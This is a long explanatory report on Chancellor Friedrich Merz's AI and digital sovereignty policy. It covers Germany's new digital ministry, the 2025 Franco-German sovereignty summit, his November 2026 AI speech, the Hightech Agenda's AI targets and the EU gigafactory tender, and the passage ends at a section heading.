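# Friedrich Merz on AI, digital sovereignty and Germany's AI ambitions

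## Merz's path to office, the coalition's AI promises and the new digital ministry

Friedrich Merz, leader of the Christian Democratic Union (CDU), has been Chancellor of Germany since 6 May 2025. He governs in a coalition with the CDU's Bavarian sister party, the CSU, and the Social Democrats (SPD). His government wants Germany to become a leading nation in artificial intelligence and Europe to depend less on American technology. It has also pressed the European Union to loosen its rules for AI. Merz links these aims to a long-standing German complaint that the state is slow and relies on paper, and on his first day in office he created a ministry to deal with it.

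### From corporate law to the chancellery

Merz, born in 1955, is a lawyer by training. He sat in the European Parliament from 1989 to 1994 and then in the Bundestag, the German parliament, until 2009. He led the joint CDU/CSU group there until Angela Merkel replaced him in 2002. He then moved into business, working as a corporate lawyer for the international firm Mayer Brown and sitting on company boards. From 2016 to 2020 he chaired the supervisory board of the German arm of BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager. He failed twice to win the CDU leadership before party members chose him at the end of 2021.

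In those years he spoke publicly mainly about taxes, capital markets and the burden of regulation. He became widely known in 2003 for a tax plan so simple that a return would fit on a beer mat. His books *Mehr Kapitalismus wagen* (2008) and *Neue Zeit. Neue Verantwortung.* (2020) are mainly about the market economy. His record on AI before May 2025 is thin. The CDU and CSU did call for a federal digital ministry in their joint programme for the February 2025 election, but their pitch centred on economic promises. In an April 2025 leaflet on the coming change of policy, CDU Hamburg (2025) advertised faster write-offs for investment, lower corporation tax from 2028 and a 25 per cent cut in bureaucracy costs for business.

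On 21 October 2025, Merz broke ground for an AI innovation park in Heilbronn, in the south-western state of Baden-Württemberg. In his speech there, *Rede von Bundeskanzler Friedrich Merz beim Spatenstich für den Innovationspark Künstliche Intelligenz*, Merz (2025) recalled a talk with the head of Microsoft at that year's World Economic Forum in Davos, some months before he became Chancellor. The Microsoft chief had told him that the Germans did not know what a treasure they had in their medium-sized companies and those companies' data, and that they only had to make better use of it together. Merz took this as encouragement and did not mention that Microsoft is one of the suppliers on which Germany depends.

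The rest of the speech reads like Merz's arguments about the economy in general, applied to AI. He argued that Germany has excellent basic research and a strong industrial base but fails to connect them. He named slow permits, overcomplicated regulation, too little venture capital, and high taxes and levies as obstacles.

### Two terms

Two expressions recur in his government's AI policy. The first, *digital sovereignty*, means the ability of a state, or of Europe as a whole, to choose, run and replace its key digital technology without depending wholly on foreign suppliers. Karsten Wildberger, the digital minister, gave the government's usual interpretation in his speech opening the IFA electronics fair in Berlin on 4 September 2026, *Rede des Bundesministers für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung, Dr. Karsten Wildberger* (Wildberger, 2026). He described digital sovereignty as freedom of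 choice rather than isolation, which includes testing technologies, switching providers, setting standards and being able to say no. By this definition, a ministry can use American software and still be sovereign if it could realistically switch away from it.

It is less clear how anyone would measure that. In May 2026, a year after taking office, the government told parliament that its ministries were still working on a fuller definition of the term and a description of the goal.

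A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general AI models available at a given time. American companies build the leading ones, so using the best AI can conflict with digital sovereignty.

### What the coalition partners promised

The CDU, CSU and SPD set out their programme in the coalition agreement of spring 2025. Merz likes to repeat its best-known phrase on AI, that Germany should become a "leading AI nation". In Heilbronn he cited this aim from the agreement and called it ambitious but realistic. He then went further than the agreement and said that Germany should lead in as many future technologies as possible.

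The coalition partners backed the phrase with more specific promises. They wanted stronger AI research, which the government later took up in its Hightech Agenda, and more computing power in Germany, including at least one AI gigafactory (a very large data centre with EU funding). They promised to apply the EU AI Act, which sets duties for AI systems according to risk, with little bureaucracy, but came to disagree about how little. They also planned a "Deutschland-Stack", a common technical platform on which federal, state and local offices can build public services instead of each buying or programming its own.

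The social chapter of *Koalitionsvertrag 2025* (2025) indicates what digital administration was supposed to mean for ordinary people. "The processes must be digitalised," the partners wrote. Offices were to use data they already hold to tell people about benefits they may be entitled to, and to make applying simpler. That would reverse the usual order, in which citizens have to discover a benefit and then prove their claim. The plan also requires agencies to share data, which German authorities have found hard for both legal and technical reasons.

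The negotiators also wanted to allow AI in policing. Drafts from the coalition talks, dated 24 March 2025 and published by Table.Briefings (2025), would let security authorities use AI, among other means, to search and analyse data automatically and to match biometric data after the fact against public material on the internet. Such use would have to respect the constitution and digital sovereignty. The passage was not in square brackets, unlike neighbouring passages on apparently disputed powers, such as covert access to computers.

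### Building a ministry out of six others

Merz created the Federal Ministry for Digital and State Modernisation (the digital ministry) by decree on 6 May 2025. Earlier governments had divided this work among several ministries. The Interior Ministry ran the digitalisation of public offices and much of the federal government's own IT, the Transport Ministry handled telecoms networks, and the Justice Ministry worked on reducing bureaucracy. The most detailed account of how these responsibilities were combined is *Ein Jahr Bundesministerium für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung*, the federal government's May 2026 reply to questions from the Greens in parliament.

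| Transferring ministry | Established posts moved | Other posts moved |
|---|---|---|
| Interior | 264.1 (12 more to come) | 25.4 (2 more to come) |
| Transport | 102.6 | 26 |
| Economy | 44 | 4 |
| Finance | 40 | 1 |
| Justice | 23 | 6 |
| Chancellery | 6 | 3.6 |

That makes about 546 posts, more than half of them from the Interior Ministry. The Chancellery gave up fewer than ten.

Merz chose Wildberger, a manager with no political career, to lead the ministry. Wildberger had run Ceconomy, the company behind the electronics chains MediaMarkt and Saturn. The ministry's purpose, as Merz describes it, probably explains the choice. In Heilbronn he said the government was cutting red tape and had even created a separate ministry for the job. Wildberger's task is closer to reorganising a large company than to directing research policy, which is the responsibility of another minister, Dorothee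 Bär, who also leads on the Hightech Agenda.

Merz also said in Heilbronn that for the first time in the history of the Federal Republic such a ministry had all the powers it needed. Its strongest power is a veto over other ministries' IT spending, which covers projects that cost at least 500,000 euros a year or 3 million euros over their lifetime, and cheaper ones of strategic importance. By the end of March 2026 the ministry had reviewed more than 200 projects. It gave advice or imposed conditions in over 50 cases and rejected a few projects. The number of projects before it rose tenfold in April as the ministries prepared the 2027 budget. AI is one of the points it checks for that budget.

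The veto is real but has gaps. The security agencies, everything under the defence ministry and the general financial administration are exempt. The veto applies only to the direct federal administration, so it also excludes the large social insurance bodies, as well as the states and municipalities, where citizens do most of their business with the state. When Greens in parliament asked whether the veto would be extended, the government called the present arrangement effective. It plans an evaluation for 2028.

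The digital ministry itself was slow to set up. Until the end of March 2026 it relied on IT support from the ministries its staff had come from. Staff spent more than a year in temporary offices before moving, in June 2026, into a building where a Health Ministry sign still hung on the door, according to the Walsroder Zeitung's *Digitalminister Karsten Wildberger treibt Staatsmodernisierung voran*. On 30 April 2026 the ministry had 109 vacancies, 22 of them in the minister's and state secretaries' own offices. The government attributed these to normal turnover and the ministry's continuing build-up. Asked what had gone wrong in the first year, it replied that the expected challenges had arisen and that the staff had mastered them. It did not list the ministry's contracts with outside consultants, saying it had too little time to answer.

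The Greens, who had wanted a digital ministry, complained that delays had marked its first year and that it had not become the strategic centre of German digital policy. The federal government's answers on the coalition's promises partly support this criticism. The coalition had announced "ambitious targets" for open-source software, which makes it easier to change supplier because anyone may inspect and adapt the code. A year later the government had no target figures and was waiting for a European strategy before discussing how to measure progress. It described the promised legal right to open government data as "an ongoing process" and was examining options for reforming the constitutional article on IT cooperation between the federal level and the states. It kept no running overview of the federal administration's digital dependencies and pointed instead to studies from 2019, 2021 and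 2025, the last of them on large language models in federal offices.

### The modernisation agenda

Wildberger's main programme is the modernisation agenda for the state, which the cabinet approved on 1 October 2025. Merz presented it as economic policy. "We aspire to return to the top," he said that day, according to Murray's *German government looks to AI and cutting red tape to revive economy* (Reuters, 2025). The main target is to cut bureaucracy costs by 25 per cent by 2029. DW's *How the German government is going all in on AI* (2025) says the agenda also includes more online services and the use of AI in government and the courts, and cites critics who doubted how much of this served the public interest. Wildberger opened the Bundestag debate on the agenda on 17 October, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Stenografischer Bericht* (2025).

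The agenda binds only federal bodies. A second, federal-state agenda, which the Chancellor negotiates with the state premiers, covers the states and municipalities. Wildberger sorts all work within his own ministry under eight "breakthrough projects" and tracks progress with internal indicators, so outsiders have to rely on what he chooses to report.

The government's plans for AI are at very different stages. In November 2025 its project list, published by Table.Media (2025), included a Foreign Office paper on introducing AI into visa procedures once applications arrive digitally. Wildberger said at the IFA that the government wants AI to cut the time infrastructure permits take by up to 80 or 90 per cent, but his ministry was still working on the solution.

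The "Agentic AI Hub" has got further, though on a small scale. It tests AI agents in local government. These programs carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. DigitalService, the federal government's own software company, runs the pilots. The ministry agreed on a budget of up to 500,000 euros for materials and services, of which 212,849 euros went to the pilot projects. Evaluators check whether an agent fits a municipality's existing systems, produces correct and lawful results, and could be used elsewhere. The ministry will then pick agents for wider trials. As of May 2026, it had not finished planning what would follow those trials or decided whether the money could also pay for permanent use. A pilot of this size can show that an agent works in a town hall, but it gives little evidence of whether thousands of offices with different software could run one.

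Everyday use of AI is more established. Federal staff have a central AI platform, KIPITZ, which the Bundesregierung (2026) described in a July 2026 reply to the Left party. It runs in the government's own data centres, passes no data to outside AI companies and may process documents at the lowest classification level. A public register, the "marketplace of AI possibilities", lists AI systems that federal, state and local bodies use or plan, so that one office can adopt a system that another has tried.

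The detailed rules vary between ministries and agencies. The Economy Ministry lets staff use KIPITZ only after they complete a five-module online course that takes about two hours. The Finance Ministry permits public AI services only for material that is already public, and only without logging in. Customs officers may use only the systems that the customs administration has prescribed. For sensitive work, KIPITZ is the clearest case so far of digital sovereignty in practice, because the state controls where the data goes. However, a state-controlled data centre can still run models made by others.

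### The Chancellor tries it himself

On an official visit to Baden-Württemberg, Merz said he was trying out an AI system on his computer and had asked it to draft wording for a change to the Income Tax Act. He found the suggestions surprisingly concrete, but the system had not taken account of a recent amendment to the law. This account comes from *Merz Says He Is Testing AI for Government Work*, an undated Particle.news summary of a report by the German news agency dpa.

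The subject was the Aktivrente, or "active pension", a tax break meant to keep older people in work. Employees who keep working after reaching the normal retirement age can earn up to 2,000 euros a month tax-free. The Finance Ministry explained to the cabinet that the tax break is a new exemption in section 3, number 21, of the Income Tax Act and covers only employment subject to social insurance contributions (BMF, 2025).

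The idea is simple, and a language model can put it into legal German without much trouble. The form is harder, because a German amending law is a list of instructions for editing an existing text, such as inserting a number or replacing a sentence. Each instruction depends on the exact version of that text. The real Aktivrente bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur steuerlichen Förderung von Arbeitnehmerinnen und Arbeitnehmern im Rentenalter* (2025), went to parliament over Merz's name. It therefore begins by identifying the Income Tax Act in its 2009 version, as last amended on 14 July 2025. A drafter who works from an older version may cite the wrong text or insert a provision under a number that another law has already used.

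It is not known which amendment Merz's tool overlooked, but the mistake is typical of language models, which learn from text up to a certain date and miss later changes unless they look them up. A reliable link to the current statute book might have prevented it. Researchers are working on tools for this kind of drafting. In *KI-gestützte Gesetzgebung*, Schultz, Pospisil and colleagues interviewed people who draft laws for the federal and state governments, then built LegisLLM, a prototype that guides drafters through wording an amending law, with an example from tax law.

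Merz caught the error, as the government expects its officials to do. The episode shows that he was curious enough to experiment with AI and, as a lawyer, able to check the result. He called AI profoundly disruptive but announced no decision to introduce such drafting in the ministries, so the episode is not evidence of a policy.

In June 2026 the weekly *Die Zeit* reported that AI had written all of at least one speech by Merz's digital minister, Wildberger, and probably whole passages of others, including four Bundestag speeches. The *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, which does not publish AI-generated text in original contributions, removed a guest article of his from its website. *Handelsblatt* took down another while it checked the text.

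The Left party asked the government which speeches had involved AI, which model was used and what the prompts were. The government gave no list and said that it had no further information. It argued, citing the AI Act, that content and responsibility lie with people, and that a text a person has checked for substance and style does not normally need a label. The government's own guidelines for federal offices do contain that rule on checked texts. They also recommend openness about AI, especially in communication with the public, because openness builds trust. The newspapers' reaction suggests that Wildberger was not open enough, even if he followed the rule on checked texts.

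### Results by autumn 2026

At the IFA in September, Wildberger counted 43 relief measures between November 2025 and the summer, worth 10.4 billion euros a year. This is the government's own figure, and it covers faster permits as well as less bureaucracy, so it does not show progress towards the 25 per cent target. His next large project was a law to abolish thousands of reporting duties. Each ministry would have to justify keeping a duty, whereas at present Wildberger has to argue for dropping it. He conceded that this reversal was legally difficult. He also wanted Germany to have one interpretation of data protection law instead of 17 from separate federal and state authorities.

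Outside observers judged the modernisation less favourably than the minister did. In June, *Die Staatsmodernisierung zieht sich* (Maier, 2026), published in the newspaper *taz*, described the modernisation as dragging on; the Left objected that the agenda cut into workers' rights. The day before Wildberger presented his one-year report on 7 October 2026, the German digital industry association Bitkom pressed for more speed, even though the report contained some progress, according to the Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Digitalisierung*. When he presented the report, Bitkom (2026) called a modern and digital administration a precondition for people's trust in the state. The Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Karsten Wildberger* concluded that people could notice the modernisation of the state but could also miss it.

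## Digital sovereignty from the 2025 Berlin summit to the 2026 Digital Summit

On 26 September 2025, Merz told a business audience in Berlin that Germany still depended far too much on American software. He wanted Europe to become "more independent, more sovereign" and to build up its own data centres. His host, the Schwarz group, had a commercial interest in this message. It owns the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland, but it also sells cloud services (computing power and storage that customers rent over the internet).

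He gave political reasons. Murray (2025), in *Germany's Merz says Europe still far too dependent on software from US*, reported Merz as saying that people in the United States no longer observed the rules, and that the country had changed so fundamentally that the next election would not reverse it. If he is right, Germany cannot simply wait for a friendlier president, and it makes sense to pay something now to depend less on American suppliers. Within four weeks, in Heilbronn, he sounded less wary and quoted the head of Microsoft as encouragement.

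### The Franco-German summit

By the time of that speech, France and Germany had already announced a summit on the subject, on 29 August 2025 at the Franco-German Council of Ministers, a regular joint meeting of the two cabinets. The Summit on European Digital Sovereignty took place on 18 November at the Gasometer in Berlin, where the organisers expected more than 1,000 guests, according to BMDS's *Summit for More Digital Sovereignty Starts in Berlin* (2025). Merz and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, gave the main speeches. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, and ministers from 23 EU member states attended, according to the Federal Chancellery's *Starting signal for a more independent Europe* (2025). The heads of the German software company SAP and the French AI developer Mistral also took part.

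Merz argued that the United States and China dominated AI, cloud computing, quantum technology and microelectronics, and that Europe could not leave the field to them. "Digital sovereignty has costs, but the costs of digital dependence are even higher," he said, according to AFP's *Merz, Macron vow to fight for European digital 'sovereignty'* (2025). But he limited the aim, saying Europe should seek sovereignty "at least in those areas where it is possible and achievable" (Hallam and Jones, 2025, *Germany news*). He wanted no virtual walls, and he did not think politicians could create sovereignty through regulation or subsidies. Business, science and civil society would have to help shape it.

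Macron spoke more bluntly of "a refusal of being a vassal" and complained about a fascination with non-European products. He agreed with Merz that Europe had regulated its own companies too early and should innovate first.

Merz thanked companies for pledging to invest more than 12 billion euros in Europe's digital economy, but AFP noted that he gave no details. The Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, described the sum as promised private investment. Some of the announcements were concrete, including a data centre in which the Schwarz group is investing billions. Companies also presented 18 AI partnerships worth one billion euros in total, including one between SAP and Mistral for "sovereign" services.

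At the summit, Austria introduced a declaration for all EU member states, as Table.Media's *Digital summit* (2025) reported. In the *Berlin Declaration for European Digital Sovereignty* (2025), the governments define sovereignty as the ability to act autonomously and choose their own solutions freely, while working with global partners where possible. They explicitly rule out isolation and protectionism. Wildberger used a similar definition at the IFA in 2026. The Federal Chancellery's account of the summit defines digital sovereignty more loosely, as removing bureaucratic hurdles and creating practical rules that promote innovation, and adds that self-sufficiency is not the goal. By that definition, almost any deregulation counts as a gain in sovereignty, even if American companies benefit most.

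### The state as anchor customer

Merz had ruled out regulation and subsidy as the main route, so he proposed that the state help by buying. The federal administration would rely more on European digital products and become an "anchor customer", a buyer that orders early and in volume so that young or domestic suppliers can grow. A large public order gives a small company predictable income and a reference to show other customers. Merz pointed to defence, where the state already plays this role, and wanted to extend the idea.

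Merz's one dated commitment was to give the federal administration "sovereign digital workplaces" over the next three years, so that the state could keep working in a crisis. According to heise's *Sovereignty Summit*, he did not say whether this meant giving up Microsoft Office. Parts of the Chancellery were already using openDesk, an alternative office package promoted by the German company Zendis. France has a closely related package called La Suite Numérique.

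Merz said the state could not dictate what private companies bought, but that they should consider who holds the "master key" to a digital product before paying for it.

### Where Paris and Berlin differed

The two governments disagreed about how far to favour European suppliers. Macron wanted customers to choose a European product wherever one existed, and treated this as a matter of loyalty. He argued that China buys only Chinese products and the Americans strongly prefer American ones, so Europe alone fails to favour its own companies. His economy minister, Roland Lescure, asked for a "principle of European preference" in public procurement and regulation, though he too did not want to exclude American providers in general.

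Merz did not reject "Buy European" clauses and supported joint purchasing across borders, but he did not want to shut out anyone who followed the rules. A ministry choosing between a good American product and an adequate European one would have to take the European one under Macron's approach, but could still take the American one under Merz's. The state might then do very little for European suppliers as an anchor customer.

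The two governments differed mainly in emphasis on regulation. heise's *European Digital Summit* contrasted Wildberger, who complained that the rules were too complicated, with Lescure, who wanted the EU to enforce its existing laws against large platforms. Still, the two governments jointly asked the Commission to apply one of those laws, the Digital Markets Act, to cloud services and to examine its use for AI. In their paper they accused some cloud and AI companies of "predatory practices". Both also welcomed a delay to some duties under the AI Act.

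They had no common position on taxing digital companies. The German coalition agreement provides for a "platform levy", but Merz, who had just argued that Europe must be able to decide for itself, said his government was still discussing what the levy would apply to. He said the question of how the United States might react would arise only after that.

Some in the industry wanted a harder line. Jan Oetjen, who runs the Berlin router maker Fritz, called on both governments to carry out sovereignty measures without compromise and, if necessary, alone.

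### What came of the promises

A year later, the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, a German digital rights organisation, wrote in *KI als Gesellschaftspolitik* (2026) that Merz and Macron had promised a new start, but only a little had started to change. It did not assess the promises individually, and their outcomes have differed.

The three-year period for sovereign workplaces runs until late 2028, so Merz has not broken that promise. The companies' 12 billion euros are hard to track because nobody published what the total included or when they would spend it. Deregulation moved fastest. The EU institutions agreed on amendments to the AI Act in May 2026.

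The anchor-customer promise looks weakest. Merz set no date and no share of federal spending for European suppliers, so there is no target to measure his government against. In May 2026 the government still had neither open-source targets nor an overview of its digital dependencies, which does not suggest much urgency. It needs that overview to know where to reduce them. In July the Greens were still asking the government to strengthen the state's role as an anchor customer for European and open-source AI, and to draw up a full inventory of digital dependencies with binding timetables for reducing them. They had first asked for the inventory in November 2025.

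Merz had named civil society as a partner in 2025, but it had little part in the government's Digital Summit a year later. *Ein Digitalminister auf Mission* (Menhard, 2026) reports that the organisers either did not invite its representatives or moved them to side events. At the summit, Wildberger divided people into a "Team Yes" and a "Team No" on AI and invited everyone to join the first. Merz's speech there was more reflective.

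### The American export controls of June 2026

Between the two summits, Europe saw what dependence can mean in practice. *Europa zum KI-Standort machen* (Lenhard, Detzer and colleagues, 2026), a motion that the Greens put to the Bundestag on 2 July, reports that in June 2026 the US administration placed the newest models of Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, under export controls, and that users outside the United States lost access to them. The motion calls this a renewed "wake-up call" for Europe, which is the view of an opposition party and not a position of the Bundestag or the government.

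The case differs from the older worry about office software, because a program installed on a ministry's own computers keeps working for a while even if relations with the supplier's country turn bad. Most frontier models run on the supplier's servers, so a customer whose access ends loses the model the same day, along with whatever it had built on it. A foreign government can therefore cut off the service even if the supplier doesn't want it to.

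It is unclear how long the controls lasted. In its November 2026 plans, the German government assumed that companies could use American frontier models, which suggests the cut-off was temporary or partial. It is also unclear what, if anything, Merz said about the controls, but they fit the warnings he had given about American reliability nine months earlier.

### Merz's speech of 2 November 2026

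Merz gave his fullest statement on AI at the Digital Summit in Berlin. "I want to understand AI as automated problem-solving competence," he said, according to Euronews' *Merz* (2026). He described AI as a general-purpose technology that can increasingly automate problem-solving in every area of the economy, research and society.

Merz's argument about sovereignty depends on this unusually broad definition. If AI is a general ability to solve problems, a country that has to get it from others depends on them in everything else as well, which is not true of an ordinary import such as coffee. He argued that as AI spreads, countries that do not control the technology will rely more and more on those that do. He asked who would in future be able to shape the technological foundations of their own freedom, and called this "a truly existential question".

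Merz drew two conclusions, one far more ambitious than the other. At a minimum, Germany must "at all costs, avoid becoming entirely dependent on third parties", as *Chancellor Friedrich Merz says Germany and Europe must build their own AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported from a Reuters account. He also wanted Germany to develop and operate its own technology along the whole supply chain, from hardware to software, which he admitted would take an enormous technological and organisational effort. A single capable European model might be enough to avoid *entire* dependence, but no country controls the whole chain today. Even the leading American chip designers rely on factories in Taiwan, which use machines from the Dutch company ASML. Merz's stated aim had grown considerably since a year earlier, when he wanted sovereignty only where it was achievable.

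Working with partners could make the ambition less far-fetched. Merz had just returned from a five-day trip to Singapore, Japan and South Korea, and he said Germany wanted to work with like-minded governments, naming Canada and France. If "own technology" includes what trusted partners supply, the ambition looks more like choosing whom to depend on, which would be a reasonable aim but a more modest one than controlling the whole chain. That aim is also hard to reconcile with another line from the speech, "Only if we are frontrunners can we be sovereign," a standard by which most of Europe could never be sovereign in AI.

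Merz surprised his critics by putting people at the centre and calling AI a matter of social policy. He said that society was undergoing an epochal change that was shifting power and resources on a huge scale, and that politics should respond calmly and according to its values. The pace of politics, he said, is the pace of human life. The freenet.de report *Merz* (2026) summarised his position as seeing no reason for haste at any price, and his party's account, Kerl's *Merz* (2026), presented the call for AI to follow human values as his central message. The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie suspected that his speechwriter had read *Magnifica humanitas*, the papal encyclical on AI, and welcomed the result.

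The risks he described were mainly political: a loss of control to foreign suppliers and a concentration of power. Leisegang (2026) objected in *Im Takt der Wirtschaft* that Merz did not explain how his hopes for automated problem-solving fit with the errors, invented facts and biases of language models. Leisegang and the Zentrum both examined the speech critically, and neither reports any passage on AI systems that escape human control or help people build weapons, the dangers that worry many AI safety researchers most. Merz's demand that AI follow human values touches on these researchers' concern, but he seems to have meant it as a political principle and did not turn it into a technical requirement or a new rule for developers.

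His government was also in more of a hurry than the speech implied. On the same day, its AI task force gave Germany at most 18 months to decide its main direction.

### The dual strategy

Under what it calls its dual strategy, the government relies on American frontier models for now while it tries to get European ones developed that can compete with them. Leisegang describes the American models as a kind of bridge. The government argues that German companies need the best models now to remain competitive, and that Europe's own are not ready.

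There are good reasons for this position. A machine builder that waits several years for a European model may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't wait, and would then have less to spend on European AI later. Language models may also be easier to replace than older software. They take instructions in ordinary language, so a company that keeps its data and its own programs separate from the model can, in principle, switch suppliers.

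The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie argues that German governments have in effect followed the same strategy for decades, using foreign technology while promising their own, and that dependence on American companies has steadily grown. It gives no figures, and AI need not repeat the history of office software or the cloud. But Merz himself had conceded in September 2025 that the dependence on American software was far too great, and that dependence grew out of earlier reliance on foreign technology that was meant to be temporary. The same could happen with AI as companies train their staff on one supplier's tools and build their processes around them. Their fees also help to pay for that supplier's next model, so a European developer has to catch up with a competitor that its own future customers are helping to fund.

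Leisegang objects that the bridge may not lead to digital sovereignty, rather than that it deepens the dependence. In his view, the government has watered down its 2025 aims and is spending a fraction of what American companies invest in AI. The Ifo Institute, a leading German economic research institute, also found the country poorly prepared for the AI boom, citing its small high-tech sector, skills shortage and continued reliance on paper. The government also wants to loosen data protection so that developers can train models on personal data, which Leisegang says would help the dominant American and Chinese companies first. That is plausible, because they have the most computing power to use on such data, although European developers would gain access to it as well.

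The government can reply that sovereignty never meant self-sufficiency. This is consistent with its statements since 2025 and answers the charge that buying American models is in itself a betrayal. It does not settle the dispute, because the critics are not asking for self-sufficiency and object instead to a dependence that keeps growing. By the government's own definition, sovereignty depends on whether a ministry or a company could switch. The June controls were a rare chance to find out, but without an overview of its dependencies, the government could hardly have known in advance which of its offices would be in trouble. The strategy would be easier to defend if it included a date by which European models should be good enough for certain uses, or a plan for the next time access to American models stops.

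Lenhard and colleagues argue that Germany's chances do not depend only on the race to build ever larger models. They want support for smaller, specialised models that use German industry's data and need less computing power. Such models could reduce the dependence in factories fairly soon, but they would not replace a frontier model for research or general office work. Building a competitive frontier model takes computing power on a very large scale, which American companies are also helping to supply. Amazon and Nvidia were among the companies that pledged investments at the government's summit in October 2026.

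## Computing power, research targets and investment

Germany's plan to get that computing power and build a frontier model with it is part of the Hightech Agenda, the research and technology programme the cabinet approved on 30 July 2025. The agenda concentrates federal support on six key technologies: AI, quantum technology, microelectronics, biotechnology, fusion and climate-neutral energy, and climate-neutral mobility. Merz opened its launch conference in Berlin on 29 October 2025 and credited the idea to his research minister, Dorothee Bär.

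### What Merz said in Heilbronn and Berlin

Eight days before the launch, Merz broke ground on the AI park in Heilbronn, where the Schwarz group and its founder's foundation are building laboratories, data centres and offices for 5,000 people. Merz called the park a bet on Germany's potential to become Europe's main location for AI. He said Germany wanted and needed at least one of the AI gigafactories the EU was planning, and thanked the Schwarz group for offering to build one.

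At the launch he echoed Philippe Aghion, the French economist who had just won the Nobel prize in economics, in warning that the United States and China must not decide the technological future alone. In *Rede von Bundeskanzler Friedrich Merz zum Auftakt der Hightech-Agenda Deutschland*, Merz (2025) said that innovation policy was a high priority for his government and that he was inclined to call it the highest. He repeated his complaint from Heilbronn that Germany is bad at turning excellent research into products, and added that promising start-ups go abroad, often to the United States, when they need large sums to grow. He also retold his story about the head of Microsoft, this time adding the advice that Germans should talk a little less about data protection and a bit more about using data.

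The figures largely support his diagnosis. In *Entwicklung und Anwendung von künstlicher Intelligenz in Deutschland und Europa* (2026), the Expertenkommission Forschung und Innovation (EFI), a panel that advises the federal government, ranked Germany fifth in the world for scientific papers on AI in 2024. Between 2023 and 2025, Germany produced nine of the models that the research group Epoch AI counts as significant, mostly from research institutes that often worked with American partners. EU investors put 13.1 billion dollars of venture capital into AI in 2025, compared with 119.8 billion from American investors.

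At both events, Merz's main figure was a goal for the state and business together to spend at least 3.5 per cent of GDP a year on research and development by 2030. The goal covers all research, not just AI, and companies decide on much of that spending themselves. There are some specific sums, such as the more than two billion euros for fusion research by 2029 that heise online's *Hightech Agenda* reported from the launch. For AI, however, the government has made every federal measure conditional on available budget funds.

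### The AI targets and their dates

Merz had promised a roadmap with milestones for each technology. The one for AI, Hightech Agenda Deutschland's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), appeared in May 2026. Its main targets are these:

| Year | Target |
|---|---|
| 2027 | Access in Germany to a powerful base model; new supercomputers running in Munich and Stuttgart |
| 2028 | An EU AI gigafactory running in Germany; at least three European frontier AI labs |
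| 2029 | More than 50 per cent of small and medium-sized manufacturers using AI in their core processes; at least three AI systems for particular fields |
| 2030 | A frontier model; AI computing capacity at least quadrupled; 4,000 AI start-ups, four times as many as in 2025; 10 per cent of economic output based on AI |

A base model is a general model that others adapt for their own purposes. The 2027 target is modest because it requires only access to such a model and sets no level of performance. The 2030 target of a frontier model may be easier to meet than it sounds because its wording is broad. The milestone is "one of the next" leading AI models, systems or tools, developed in Germany or elsewhere in Europe with German participation. A good French model with a German partner would count, and so might a tool that isn't a model. The roadmap proposes judging the result by its size and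 benchmark scores but specifies no score.

Rolf Schumann, co-chief executive of Schwarz Digits, the Schwarz group's IT arm, thinks the contest in large language models is already lost, according to heise online's *Commission Competition and AI*. He sees Germany's chance in the next wave of AI, which would draw on industrial knowledge and the laws of physics. He has a commercial interest in this view, since his company sells data centre services to industrial customers, but the view also fits the three specialised systems planned for 2029. Those are probably more achievable than a general frontier model.

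The manufacturing target is easier to check against a starting point. In Germany, 26.0 per cent of companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 11.6 per cent two years earlier, according to Eurostat figures cited by EFI. Among companies with 10 to 49 employees, the share was 23.1 per cent. Reaching 50 per cent by 2029 looks possible at that pace, but the survey counts companies whose staff use a simple chat tool, while the target concerns core processes, such as controlling a production line. The starting level for the target must therefore be lower, and these figures don't measure it.

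The roadmap repeats the state's promise to act as an anchor customer, with a date of 2030, and for the first time adds indicators, namely the number of AI-based public services and the number of entries on the "marketplace of AI possibilities". Neither measures whether the state bought from European suppliers, so a ministry could improve both figures with American software. Buying European is also legally contested. Wildberger counts a tender for a sovereign administrative cloud among his successes, but a consortium around Google has filed a complaint against the award.

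*One Year of Germany's Hightech Agenda*, by the German chambers of commerce (DIHK), describes many of the agenda's proposals as too vague and not well enough suited to smaller companies. The AI roadmap is fairly precise about dates but much less so about who will pay.

### How the EU chooses and funds a gigafactory

The 2028 gigafactory depends on a European competition that Germany can't decide. The competition began in mid-2025, when 76 consortia told the European Commission they were interested in running a gigafactory. Under an EU regulation from December 2025, the EU pays at most 17 per cent of the capital investment, the participating member states pay at least as much as the EU, and private investors pay the rest. In return, the operator gives public users a share of the computing capacity that corresponds to the subsidy.

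On 30 July 2026 the Commission opened the bidding for up to seven sites. EuroHPC, the EU's joint body for supercomputing, runs the procedure, and 18 member states take part, including Germany. Companies, public bodies and investors bid together as a consortium, for one site or for a network across borders. The Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Digitale Souveränität* sets out two classes:

| | Smaller class | Larger class |
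|---|---|---|
| Sites | up to 4 | up to 3 |
| EU money per site, phase one | up to €100 million | up to €200 million |
| EU money per site, phase two | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |
| Capacity required in phase two, compared with Europe's most powerful AI factory today | at least 3 times | 4 times |

The EU uses the term "AI factory" for an existing public supercomputer with services for AI developers. The one at Jülich in western Germany has the computing power of about 24,000 H100s, a 2022 Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of AI computing power. If Jülich is the baseline, a smaller gigafactory needs the equivalent of about 72,000 H100s and a larger one about 96,000.

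If all seven sites received the maximum, the EU would pay five billion euros. Member states would match that, providing the ten billion of public money in the Commission's plan. The Commission hopes this will attract at least 20 billion from private investors. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, put the money committed so far at only about one billion euros, which matches the EU's share of phase one. Stan also pointed out that the chips will still be American.

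EFI had doubts about the scheme even before the tender opened. The subsidy helps to build a gigafactory but not to run it, and running costs are high, above all for electricity. The chips last only three to five years and become outdated sooner. After a few years, the EU might have to either pay again or let a site close. The panel also asked who would use so much capacity. In the United States, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta fill the big data centres, but Europe has no comparable companies. Many customers would be companies with little AI experience, which would need software and advice as well as chips.

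### The German bidders

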